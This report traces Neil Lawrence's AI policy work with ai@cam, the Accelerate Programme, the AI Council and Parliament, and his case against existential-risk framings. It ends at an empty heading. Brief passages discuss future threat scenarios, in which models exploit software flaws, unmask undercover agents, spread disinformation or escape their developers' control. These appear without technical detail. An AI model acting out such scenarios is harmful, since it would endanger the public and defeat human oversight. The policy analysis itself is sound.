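# AI policy work by Neil Lawrence, ai@cam and Cambridge's Accelerate Programme

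## The Cambridge programmes and their early advice to government

ai@cam is the University of Cambridge's mission on artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research teams from different departments, holds discussions about AI with members of the public, and runs a Policy Lab, which publishes briefs and brings officials together with researchers. The Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, three years older, trains Cambridge scientists to use AI in their own research. Neil Lawrence, who holds the university's DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning, helped to found both. He has also advised ministers and given evidence to Parliament, sometimes as a member of an official body and sometimes only for himself.

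The same few people were involved in all of this work, so it is easy to credit one body with what another did. The earliest advice on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language, came from a government committee on which Lawrence sat, not from either programme.

### People and funders

Lawrence took his doctorate at Cambridge in 2000 and returned as a professor in 2019. In between he worked at Microsoft Research, Manchester and Sheffield, and spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. DeepMind, the British AI company, endowed his chair. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, as Queens' College notes in *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. When the University of Cambridge announced the gift in July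 2018, it promised the holder "full academic freedom" in research.

Accelerate began in June 2020 with a donation from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In *New programme to accelerate AI research capability at Cambridge*, the University of Cambridge named Lawrence as the programme's leader and set a target of 160 trainees over five years. DeepMind helped develop the programme and offered guest lectures and the chance to apply for internships.

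An AI company paid for Lawrence's chair, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded the charity that paid for Accelerate. Academic freedom in research does not guarantee neutral advice about AI companies. The record from 2022 and 2023 is somewhat reassuring, because Lawrence and his colleagues told ministers to depend less on large overseas firms and named Google as one of them. Someone serving the donor's commercial interest would be unlikely to give that advice.

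ai@cam grew out of a review that Lawrence led in 2022 with Jessica Montgomery, then Accelerate's executive director. That May ai@cam (2022) introduced itself as an initiative still in development, and it dates its establishment to 2023. Montgomery now directs both programmes, while Lawrence sits on ai@cam's steering group with about ten other academics. In its *Annual Report 2025-26*, ai@cam describes the central investment behind it as modest. It supported 29 research projects that year, and central government added £180,000 for a scheme with local councils.

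### Which programme does the policy work

The Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery is mainly a training programme. Its *Donor Report* (2025) records over 700 researchers on its courses that year and over 1,500 since the start; by July 2026 ai@cam put the total above 2,000. These totals are not directly comparable with the target of 160, because the founders had planned structured training and many of the later participants came to a single workshop. The part closest to the original plan is a year-long Machine Learning Academy, which had 36 researchers in 2025, close to the 32 that the founders wanted in the first year. The programme also funds research projects (15 new ones in 2025, from 100 applications) and runs a clinic where engineers help scientists with their models.

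Accelerate's policy work in 2025 consisted of two workshops. In May, 40 people met to inform the European Commission's strategy on AI for science. In September, 20 researchers and officials met at the request of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to inform a similar British strategy. So Accelerate advises governments on how scientists can use AI, and very little on how to regulate it.

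ai@cam's Policy Lab has the wider remit. In its *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), ai@cam lists five briefs, on subjects such as generative AI, intellectual property and national strategy, and says that the lab advised nine government departments and convened over 200 experts from 114 organisations. These are measures of activity. A department can attend a roundtable and change nothing.

Lawrence chairs a working group for the National Commission on AI in Healthcare, a body of the medicines regulator. ai@cam includes his appointments in its annual account, though he holds them personally. It argues that its projects with councils and hospitals inform what he says in such roles, which may well be true.

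### Whitehall in 2022 and 2023

Lawrence had two standing posts inside government when LLMs became a political subject. One was on the AI Council, a committee of independent experts that had advised ministers since 2019. Its members, including Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, sat as individuals. According to the UK government's *AI Council*, the committee's job included supporting the growth of AI and promoting its use, so a recommendation from it to invest in AI was to be expected.

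He was also interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which dealt with how public bodies use data and algorithms. Alexander Martin reports in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* that there was talk of giving the centre statutory power to scrutinise that use when it was created in 2018. The centre never received this power, and in early 2023 the government moved it into DSIT, then a new department.

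DSIT published the AI White Paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, in March 2023. Ministers proposed that existing regulators, rather than a single AI regulator, would apply non-binding principles in their own fields, while central government would track risks across sectors and monitor how the framework performed. The AI Council (2022) had discussed an early version the previous September, and its minutes recorded support for the approach, along with doubts about how anyone would measure risk and whether regulators had the powers and skills they needed. Lawrence attended that meeting, and in a letter of June 2023 he still strongly supported the plan. The doubts remained, however, and that same month his board at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) discussed the need to monitor and evaluate a system with "no clear regulatory oversight".

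### The December 2022 memo

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks the AI Council had drafted a memo for ministers, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). ML@CL, the website of Lawrence's research group, describes it as a letter to the Science Minister and lists it among outputs with a substantial Cambridge contribution. The memo was nonetheless the Council's document, not a publication of ai@cam or Accelerate.

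The Council urged ministers to build "national and sovereign capability" in LLMs. Its economic argument was that most AI methods benefit from spreading skills widely, whereas LLMs need a critical mass of money, computing power and expertise in one place. British universities and start-ups lacked the critical mass that American and Chinese companies had. The Council expected open-source models to develop significantly more slowly than the leading systems. If government did nothing, the gap would widen, and Britain would come to rely on foreign suppliers for a technology it might want in schools, hospitals and public offices.

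The Council's other argument was about security. It thought hostile states were probably already using LLMs to spread disinformation and to engage British and allied personnel in chat rooms. In two to five years, it said, models might also scan software for flaws and write code to exploit them in real time, read everything on the web and pick out undercover agents, or help to inflame cultural conflict. It gave no probabilities for these future threats and cited no evidence for them.

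That window runs from December 2024 to December 2027. Others in government soon shared the worry about software. By September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had set up to study advanced models, was warning that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, The Record reported. These shared concerns do not show that the threat has materialised. The Council also expected defenders to benefit, through "white hat" uses such as detecting fake or malicious content.

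Even if the Council was right about the threat, it does not follow that the UK needs its own LLMs. A country can defend its software with a rented model, and when an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, British users get the fix too. The case for a national model also depends on whether a foreign supplier might withhold access, or whether some work is too secret to run on someone else's system. The Council alluded to these concerns when it mentioned technological sovereignty, but did not argue them through. Its formal recommendation was more cautious than its opening lines. It said government should examine the options for national capability, set out the risks of inaction, and draw up a plan with industry and universities.

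### The April 2023 briefing

Lawrence led the follow-up as head of an AI Council subgroup with Tabitha Goldstaub (the Council's chair), Wendy Hall, Nick Jennings and Marc Warner. The subgroup drew on a workshop with officials, allied governments, companies, academics and civil society, and its work resulted in the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). Foundation models, which include LLMs, are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

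The subgroup wanted progress on the usual AI policy goals, such as skills, research funding and better-equipped regulators. It also listed seven functions that a national capability in foundation models should perform. The right-hand column below combines the actions it listed with their practical implications.

| Function | Aim | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutinise | Test what models can and cannot do before deployment | A test laboratory with its own scientists, and access to companies' models |
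| Steward | Make responsible practice part of development | Standards and release protocols, and a body able to make developers follow them |
| Grow | Build up British AI companies | Public contracts that attract private investment, and public-private partnerships |
| Promote | Bring AI into areas of social need | Public bodies willing to buy early, with staff able to set guardrails and judge results |
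| Innovate | Keep UK research at the front of the next generation | Computing power and models open to universities and smaller firms |
| Collaborate | Work with other countries | Joint projects, shared information and alignment with foreign standards |
| Secure | Meet national security needs | Dependable access to the best models, and safe places to test and use them |

Some of these conflict with each other. A public sector that buys early to help British firms grow will sometimes buy before the testers have finished. "Steward" is hard to reconcile with a White Paper whose principles were not binding. Warner also had an interest related to "Grow", because he ran Faculty, the kind of British AI company that might win such contracts, though Council members did not formally represent their employers.

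The most developed proposal is in an annex on "Scrutinise". Its model is the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States founded in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in flight to Europe. By the Second World War, NACA ran a proving ground at Langley Field in Virginia, where it tested each new aircraft in wind tunnels and in the air before deployment. Its test pilots and engineers also recreated and solved problems that had appeared in use, and this work led to the first national standards for how an aeroplane should handle. NACA did not build aircraft itself. The subgroup wanted an AI equivalent, where leading scientists would test private companies' models and work with engineers in industry and government on the difficulties of deploying them.

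The analogy is good up to a point. A laboratory of this kind gives the state expertise without the cost of competing with Google. But it needs access to AI models, just as an aircraft laboratory needs aircraft. The companies with the most capable models were mostly foreign and sold directly to the public, and the subgroup proposed no power to make them submit a model for testing. The subgroup asked for "substantial resource" but gave no figure.

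The emphasis had also moved since December. The Council had then written of investing in the creation of a sovereign LLM. In April the subgroup spoke of owning some technology, gaining access to some and collaborating on the rest, and its flagship institution would build no models at all. (ai@cam's later briefs took the change of view on building UK models further.)

### What the government did next

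Ministers had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. The plan in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* looks much like the AI Council's, with "sovereign" national capabilities, money for infrastructure and public procurement, and pilots in public services within six months. The taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. On 26 April the AI Council (2023) offered its support at a meeting that Lawrence missed.

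The Council's memo was probably one of several influences on the creation of the taskforce. It came before the taskforce and used the same vocabulary, but by early 2023 plenty of people were making the same case. The Foundation for Science and Technology describes the taskforce as a partial response to "many arguments" for sovereign capability. When the government later thanked the Council, it credited members with a part in the National AI Strategy and the White Paper but did not mention the taskforce among their achievements. The April briefing already welcomed the taskforce, so it cannot have prompted its creation and could at most have shaped its work.

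Within two months the work had changed anyway. On 18 June the government made the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research at the front of his agenda in the run-up to an international summit that autumn. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute, and is now the AI Security Institute. Of the seven functions, its work comes closest to "Scrutinise", though it relies on companies agreeing to give access. Its focus on the risks of advanced models was narrower than the practical testing the subgroup had in mind, and Lawrence criticised it. The government remained undecided about the sovereign model. In November 2023 the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, told a parliamentary committee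 that the government saw its advantages "in principle" and was waiting for evidence.

By then the Council had been disbanded. At its last meeting, on 21 June 2023, which Lawrence attended, officials explained that DSIT would instead consult individual experts as issues arose. Members asked that the new arrangement keep room for "critical challenge" and for looking ahead, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2023). On 7 July, the UK government explained in *AI Council* (2023) that members' fixed terms were ending and the department wanted a wider pool of advice. The expiring terms explain why these members left, but not why ministers appointed no successors. This matters because a standing council can raise a subject that nobody in government has asked about, as this one had done with LLMs, while experts consulted individually mostly wait to be asked.

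The CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September, for much the same stated reasons and without a public announcement. Lawrence, its interim chair, told The Record that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand.

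## Evidence to Parliament in 2023 and 2026

Lawrence gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 12 September 2023, three days after the CDEI's board closed. He no longer had a standing role inside government, and he told the peers that he was not representing Cambridge either. "I am speaking independently," he said. The evidence is therefore his own, not that of ai@cam or Accelerate.

The Communications and Digital Committee was opening an inquiry into how LLMs would develop over the next three years and whether the White Paper was adequate to deal with them. Lawrence appeared alongside Ian Hogarth, eleven weeks into his job as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce; Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science; and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that publishes its models for others to use. In the transcript,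 the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the four witnesses mostly answer the peers in turn rather than debate each other, so some of the sharpest points got no reply.

### Who controls the models

Asked to separate hype from reality, Lawrence talked about the invention of writing. He had brought a 3D print of a clay tablet from the ancient city of Nippur, a record of corn yields that he called "a little Excel spreadsheet", and he compared software engineers to the scribes who wrote such tablets. He said that few people can make a computer do what they want, which gives software engineers great power, even over governments, and that LLMs might spread that power much more widely. His test was whether a car parts manufacturer in Rotherham would be able to use the technology or would fall further behind.

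Lawrence thought the answer depended partly on whether models were open or closed. Developers publish open models for others to run and adapt, but customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. He said that open-source software had let Google compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet, and that today's large companies liked closed systems because they did not want a newcomer to disrupt them. He warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He accepted that open models could help bad actors, and compared the dilemma to an old argument about online security tools, which worried the defence establishment but were necessary for shopping on the internet.

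Hogarth agreed with part of this. Outsiders don't know what data went into a closed model, the leading company's revenue funds its next lead, and a government might not want to send taxpayers' data through an American firm's system. But nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, and criminals had already adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. Hogarth also pointed out that companies often open one layer of their technology to undercut a rival in another, as Google did with Android. This is a good reply to the Google and Microsoft story, because large companies can also use openness against their competitors.

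Lawrence's other worry was how companies would make money from models. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people on its platform, whether or not this benefits them, and at the scale of a social network even simple algorithms then produce unplanned echo chambers. A company funded by subscriptions has more reason to serve its users over the longer term. He said he had no clear answer about which combination of open or closed, advertising or subscription, would win. He did not mention at this point that subscriptions shut out people who can't pay, but later in the same session he was worried about restricted access to models that had absorbed "the whole of human culture".

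When Baroness Featherstone said that the motives of big tech terrified her, Lawrence brought up Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose money had started Lawrence's programme. According to Lawrence, Schmidt thought the United States could only succeed by backing large technology companies. Lawrence objected that if those companies are in control, "we effectively have autocracy by the back door". Even if Schmidt were right, he said, a democracy would have to look for other solutions. He didn't explain how market power turns into autocracy.

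### Trust and copyright

Lord Hall asked whether engineers could fix hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that LLMs produce. Lawrence said it was not yet clear. He was more interested in who vouches for a piece of text. He thought Wikipedia works because it has editors and editorial processes, and he expected publishers and brands to matter more as misinformation spread. He doubted that watermarks for machine-written text would work, since people are unlikely to label their work in a way that lowers its value. He thought people were more likely to put their names to a text and vouch for it, even where a computer had helped.

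This argument comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Lawrence called her BBC Reith lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the three most important lectures on AI he had ever heard, although they are not about AI. He took from them the point that process cannot replace trust. He told the committee that he was wearing his dead brother's jacket and had a reputation, and that an LLM could never say the same. He argued that machines should therefore support, not replace, the people who make consequential decisions.

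Brooks took a different view, saying that regulators require doctors and lawyers to meet a minimum standard of reliability rather than be infallible, and could do the same for AI once good tests exist. That seems right about competence. But a doctor who passes the exams can still be sued or struck off, and Lawrence thought a machine lacked this exposure. A regulator could restore some of it by making the company that supplies the model liable, an option neither man discussed.

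On copyright, Lawrence referred the peers to a paper by his colleague Sylvie Delacroix. The law lets anyone read a published work but restricts copying it, and he said that LLMs had left this distinction "in tatters". He wondered what intellectual property could mean when a model draws on everybody's writing and returns nothing to the writers. He favoured data intermediaries, bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it comes from, and complained that the government's national data strategy had stalled. Brooks defended training on public material as fair use under American law and said Stability AI had received about 165 million opt-out requests. Lawrence diagnosed the problem well, but his answer seems to have offered little that a minister could act on immediately.

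### Hogarth's case for the taskforce

Hogarth said that if he had to choose, he would call AI underhyped rather than overhyped. The computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and he thought it might grow by a factor of up to another million in the next. Investment in companies pursuing superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million a decade earlier to $20 billion. He also expected capabilities to spread. OpenAI's GPT-3 had once been the only model of its size, but there were now more than a hundred others.

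He argued that the taskforce was needed because private companies now defined the frontier of AI, so government depended on them to judge their own products. He said OpenAI had made an "earnest" effort to test GPT-4 before release, but that this arrangement could not continue. When he arrived at DSIT, he had found one researcher with a background in machine learning. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with serious experience of advanced AI, even though the private sector would pay them ten times as much.

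Baroness Harding pressed Hogarth on how narrow the project was. His advisory board had the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, but no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, and said he would add others. He denied that he was ignoring the benefits of AI and said he faced "a sequencing challenge". A model that writes software well can help with cyberattacks, he argued, one that is good at biology can help someone make a weapon, and acting too late could do great harm. He recalled the WannaCry attack, which he said had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He also said that, in his experience of start-ups, new organisations that try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

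### Absorptive capacity and the £7 billion

Lawrence said he was very supportive of the taskforce's approach but doubted whether its knowledge would ever reach the rest of government. He explained his doubts using absorptive capacity, a term from management research for an organisation's ability to take in outside ideas and technology and put them to use. He said an organisation can build this capacity in two ways. It can place technical staff with the teams that do the work, as Amazon did when he worked on its supply chain. These staff understand the problem and feel that they own it, and without that, people "just deployed things that did not work". Or it can set up a central group of experts, which learns quickly but struggles to pass on what it knows.

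Lawrence leaned towards the front line but did not quite reject the central team. He said that projects also need a senior sponsor, and that the real difficulty is connecting the experts with everyone else, which makes the choice of projects very important. He had chaired a group for DSIT that suggested some projects, including work with government call centres. On security, he wondered why the Ministry of Defence wasn't in charge, as the Pentagon was in the United States. He also wanted Britain to work with Canada, since the US government could ignore either country on its own.

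Lawrence's distinction is useful, but it applies to only one of the two jobs ministers had given the taskforce, a small organisation. A central team makes sense for testing models for biological risks, because too few people could do that work to spread them around, and a civil servant in a call centre doesn't need to know how to do it. Lawrence's warning looks right for the other job, which was putting AI into services such as call centres.

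Lawrence was most critical when he discussed funding. Hogarth's account of a department with almost no expertise made him "a little annoyed", because he had been advising government for seven years. The taskforce had £100 million over five years, by his account, while UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, had about £7 billion a year. On those figures, the taskforce's annual funding was about 0.3% of UKRI's. Yet the taskforce got the attention, and hardly anyone mentioned existing investments such as the £30 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub or a new £30 million responsible AI hub.

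Hogarth never answered this, because the next question was about the Alan Turing Institute. He could have said that the £7 billion pays for research in every field, and that a university grant doesn't give a minister in-house staff who can test GPT-4. Lawrence could fairly have replied that ministers had not asked the people they were already funding. Both points seem accurate, since the government could call on plenty of outside experts but had very few of its own.

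### What the Lords concluded

The Communications and Digital Committee went on to hear 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence. The main page of its inquiry, *Large language models*, shows three written submissions, none from ai@cam or Accelerate. Submission numbers run to 120, so either programme could have submitted evidence that the page doesn't show.

The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes Lawrence in three paragraphs of its opening chapters, each time from his answer about hype. The committee took up his belief that governments had a rare moment of "steerage", his story about Google and Microsoft, and his warning about regulatory capture. It recommended that DSIT and the regulators invite systematic challenge to their policies and measure how new rules affect competition. It also told the government to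 make market competition an explicit policy objective. Lawrence's evidence supports that objective, but the wording is close to that of Brooks, who had asked for one and whose company stood to gain from it. Several others, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had also warned the committee about regulatory capture, so Lawrence was one of several witnesses who influenced it on these points.

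The committee thought the most immediate danger from LLMs was that they make existing crimes easier and cheaper. It asked for faster action on cybersecurity, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, and judged one unlikely within three years, though not impossible. Because there were no agreed warning signs, it called for work to develop them and for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models. It said that relying on voluntary promises from a few firms would be "naïve". It considered fears about existential risk exaggerated.

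The peers also thought that government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Lawrence had not said this at the hearing. He had called security "an interesting direction" and complained about how much attention a small investment was getting. The peers agreed with Hogarth that companies shouldn't be left to assess their own AI systems, but they also wanted compulsory tests, which he had not asked for.

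The government's reply disappointed the committee. On 2 May 2024 its chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to call for more action on copyright and competition. She described the government's work on copyright as "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Donelan answered two weeks later, and that summer her party lost power. When the Lords debated the report in November, Lord Vallance replied as minister, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lawrence had told the committee that Vallance's reforms helped create DSIT.

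Testing was still not mandatory two years later. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the UK's defences, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models. The AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor, still depended on companies' cooperation.

### The 2026 hearing

Lawrence gave evidence to Parliament again on 14 April 2026, this time to a House of Commons inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The other witness on his panel was Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had served with him on the AI Council. Lawrence introduced himself as a Cambridge professor and chief scientist of the company Trent AI.

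In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair opened by asking where Britain stood in the global AI race. Lawrence rejected the question, saying that a race has one winner and that Britain was not going to be "plucky Brits participating and snatching a bronze". He said trying to compete would draw effort away from health, social care and education and towards the interests of technology companies. He blamed "Life of Brian syndrome", in which ministers and executives who are unsure what to do about AI follow whoever sounds confident, much as frightened people in the Monty Python film make an ordinary man their prophet.

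Britain can decline to race, but that won't stop anyone else. The speed at which American and Chinese companies improve their models still determines what British firms can buy and what British hospitals must defend against. Lawrence acknowledged the geopolitics but argued that winning wouldn't solve the problems of British businesses. Hall went further and said that AI was "not moving as quickly as they tell us", so there was still time to work out how to measure its safety. Later evidence weakens that claim. In November the Prime Minister read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result (reproduced in part in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

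Lawrence's advice was mostly about adoption. He wanted help for small and medium-sized firms that earlier digital technologies had left behind, and better training for managers, because well-managed companies adopt new technology sooner. He argued that universities should earn as much credit for work with local businesses as for a paper in *Nature*. He said much of this needed little money, citing a planning project with a local council that had cost about £20,000. He also thought the technology had changed in favour of smaller users. He said most recent progress came from "orchestration", in which people direct several existing models to carry out a task, and that an 11-year-old could do it. Hall accepted that software had become easy to make but added that "you have to check it every step of the way".

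One MP asked about a DSIT study which found that a third of British AI leaders were considering moving abroad. Lawrence answered that government was listening too much to the supply side, the companies that sell models and infrastructure. He warned that systems imposed from the centre could end like the Post Office's Horizon software, whose faulty accounts led to the prosecution of innocent sub-postmasters. Horizon is an even better example of what he told the Lords in 2023, that people wrongly expect a computer to be always correct, because the Post Office believed the software over its own sub-postmasters.

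His single recommendation was to back the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act already gives it strong powers to keep markets open to smaller firms, and he feared that large companies had persuaded government to treat "pro-innovation" as "pro-big tech". Ministers could act on this advice without new legislation, and it is much more usable than anything he offered in 2023, when he set out the possibilities but declined to choose between them.

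Lawrence also said less about risk in 2026 than in 2023, when he discussed security, open models and bad actors, partly because Hogarth was sitting next to him. In 2026 he mentioned only briefly that orchestration carries risks, and only Hall answered when an MP asked at the end about the AI Security Institute and global governance. She had earlier called the institute the best of its kind in the world. If she is right, Hogarth's central team of experts was a good choice for testing models, but it didn't solve the problem of getting AI into ordinary workplaces, which had been the concern of Lawrence's argument about absorptive capacity from the start.

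Lawrence also said rather little about who might lose a job, although the inquiry was about the workforce. Two witnesses addressed this in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 8 July. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress described 500 call-centre workers at British Gas who were about to lose their jobs as customers turned to chatbots, and the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey warned that helping workers do more doesn't benefit all of them. Frey also said that the firms that gained most from computers were relatively decentralised, because the people using a new technology are best placed to find uses for it. This supports Lawrence's position better than Lawrence's own evidence did, but closer cooperation with front-line staff doesn't determine who gets the gains.

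### The essay and the committee's next report

Two weeks after the hearing, ai@cam published Lawrence's essay *AI Policy's Missing Half* (2026), which set out a programme based on his answers. He argued that foreign capital and software would not raise British productivity by themselves, and that the government had a policy for the supply of AI but no strategy for demand, meaning the work that firms and public services must do before AI makes them more productive.

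He proposed six lines of work:

- close the gap in adoption between large and small firms
- invest in management and organisation
- support open innovation, including open-source software
- use public contracts to give British suppliers their first customers
- value universities for the capability they build
- treat public trust and accountability as part of the infrastructure for adoption

The essay is more careful than his oral evidence. He had told the MPs that "we do not actually have to think a lot about the supply side", but the essay accepts that supply-side measures may be necessary and that large models are a necessary component. A firm that builds its business on orchestration therefore still depends on whoever owns the models it uses. Open models are the natural way to avoid this dependence, but Hall had told the committee that many of them are Chinese and that university security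 rules would not let her students use them.

The six items come without costs or an order of priority, so a minister who could fund only two would not know which to choose. Lawrence also says that almost everyone who advises government on AI has a supply-side interest. He may well be right, but he gives no figures. The byline lists his Cambridge posts but omits Trent AI, which is awkward in an essay about advisers' interests.

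The MPs did hear from the demand side in June, when manufacturers, small businesses, a county council and a trade union gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. The inquiry's page lists Microsoft, a data-centre company and investors as witnesses later on the day Lawrence spoke. The chair described the July session as the end of the inquiry. As of early November, the page showed no report.

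By then the committee, renamed and with a wider remit, had turned to safety. It began a long-term inquiry in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a week of whistleblower testimony and resignations before the inquiry opened. *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November. It cites the April hearing once in its opening pages, for Hall's argument that Britain could lead in testing and certifying AI. Less than two weeks later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote that Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles.

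The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report does cover Lawrence's demand side, but as a reason for regulation. The committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that they won't trust it without stronger safeguards. Lawrence's essay had also called trust part of the infrastructure for adoption. The committee plans further reports from the same inquiry, which covers adoption as well as safety.

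## Lawrence's case against existential-risk framings, and the replies

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Hundreds of people signed it, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. On 6 June, Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and warned her "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats".

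Lawrence didn't mention the statement, but ministers were already using the same words. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, which Dazed quoted, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". So Lawrence was disagreeing with Downing Street as well as with other scientists. He signed the letter as interim chair of the CDEI and a member of the AI Council.

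Lawrence wanted ministers to proceed with measures they already had. These included the Online Safety Bill, which would make platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. He also listed data intermediaries and the digital markets bill, which later gave the CMA its powers over large technology companies. These measures addressed harms that people could already see, but they wouldn't help much with a model that its developers couldn't control, and Lawrence gave no argument that such a model was unlikely. He relied on the White Paper's plan to monitor for emerging problems.

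But "simplistic" was a fair word for the extinction statement. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, complained that the statement contained no hint of how eight billion people would die. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and regretted it within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still thought catastrophic risk worth worrying about, but told himself to stop signing group statements.

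The letter seems to have had no effect. Hogarth's appointment, with its emphasis on safety research, followed twelve days later.

### Bletchley and the buses

Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The campaign group Connected by Data reviewed the results in its *Data Policy Digest*. In their joint declaration, the governments began with the existing uses and harms of AI, then concentrated on the "frontier", meaning the most capable models. They also announced a plan for safety testing and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, one of Hogarth's advisers.

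Several critics made much the same complaint as Lawrence had in June. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the summit's choice of topic ignored a large body of research on harms that people already knew how to address. Adrian Smith, the president of the Royal Society, who attended the summit, was more polite, saying that hype about existential risk "risks distracting" from privacy, bias and misinformation.

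Lawrence appears to have made almost no public comment on the summit. Cambridge's Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public quotes him in its account of that week, but only on how explaining research to the public can change the questions a scientist asks.

On 26 October, ai@cam, Accelerate and the Kavli Centre parked two double-decker buses on Parker's Piece in Cambridge as part of the AI Fringe, a series of public events. Inside was the Hopes and Fears Lab, a cardboard set where visitors could talk to an AI researcher for 15 minutes. They repeated it in London, without the buses, on the first day of the summit, and members of the People's Panel on AI attended. Connected by Data had convened the panel to follow the Fringe for a week, drawing its members at random from across the UK (twelve by the Kavli Centre's count, eleven by Connected by Data's). The panel finished with seven recommendations.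 The Cambridge bodies supplied scientists for the panel to question but didn't run the panel.

The buses aren't evidence of whether people worry more about their jobs or about extinction, because ai@cam planned the event around everyday life. It had announced the main themes before anyone boarded: work, creativity, health, education and security. Visitors could also suggest a topic of their own.

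Views within Cambridge also differed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the summit as a sign of agreement that future systems could do catastrophic harm. He added in The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* that work on these risks must not detract from fairness, privacy and other present concerns, whereas Lawrence's letter had seemed to imply that ministers had to choose between them.

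### Is there a scale of intelligence?

Lawrence explains the reasoning behind the letter most fully in his book *The Atomic Human* (2024). The title refers to the ancient Greek idea of an atom, a piece that can't be cut any smaller. Each time a machine learns to do something that only people could do, it cuts away part of our idea of ourselves, and Lawrence asks whether some part can never be cut away.

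Lawrence's most basic objection is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the idea of a machine that could master any intellectual task a person can. In *AI is not our enemy*, a 2025 interview with the journalist David Phelan, he called it "an absurd notion". He argued that no one kind of intelligence is best for every task, just as no one vehicle is best for both a trip to the corner shop and a journey to New York. In *AGI*, an earlier podcast by Koetsier, he explained that planning works well when a job goes as expected and improvising works well when it doesn't, but a person has to choose an approach before knowing which kind of job it is. He also traced the idea of a single scale of intelligence to Charles Spearman and Francis Galton, who wanted to rank people, and said that today's anxiety about having a better AI than China echoes their eugenics.

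The history doesn't show that the idea is wrong. The argument about trade-offs is better. It works well against anyone who expects one machine to be the best at everything, but a machine can be dangerous without meeting that standard. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines intelligence by the task. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, the more intelligent one reaches the goal with fewer resources. By that definition, a machine could outdo people at finding software flaws, then at designing a pathogen, then at persuasion, without anyone needing to give it an overall score.

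Trade-offs also matter less for software than for vehicles. A company can run a planning model and an improvising model side by side and keep whichever result is better. The "orchestration" that Lawrence recommended to MPs in 2026 is one way to do this. He told Koetsier that AI had made progress on what intellectuals admire, such as chess and translation, but very little on an American footballer's no-look pass. However, bringing down a power grid doesn't require that kind of skill.

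### Computing power and communication

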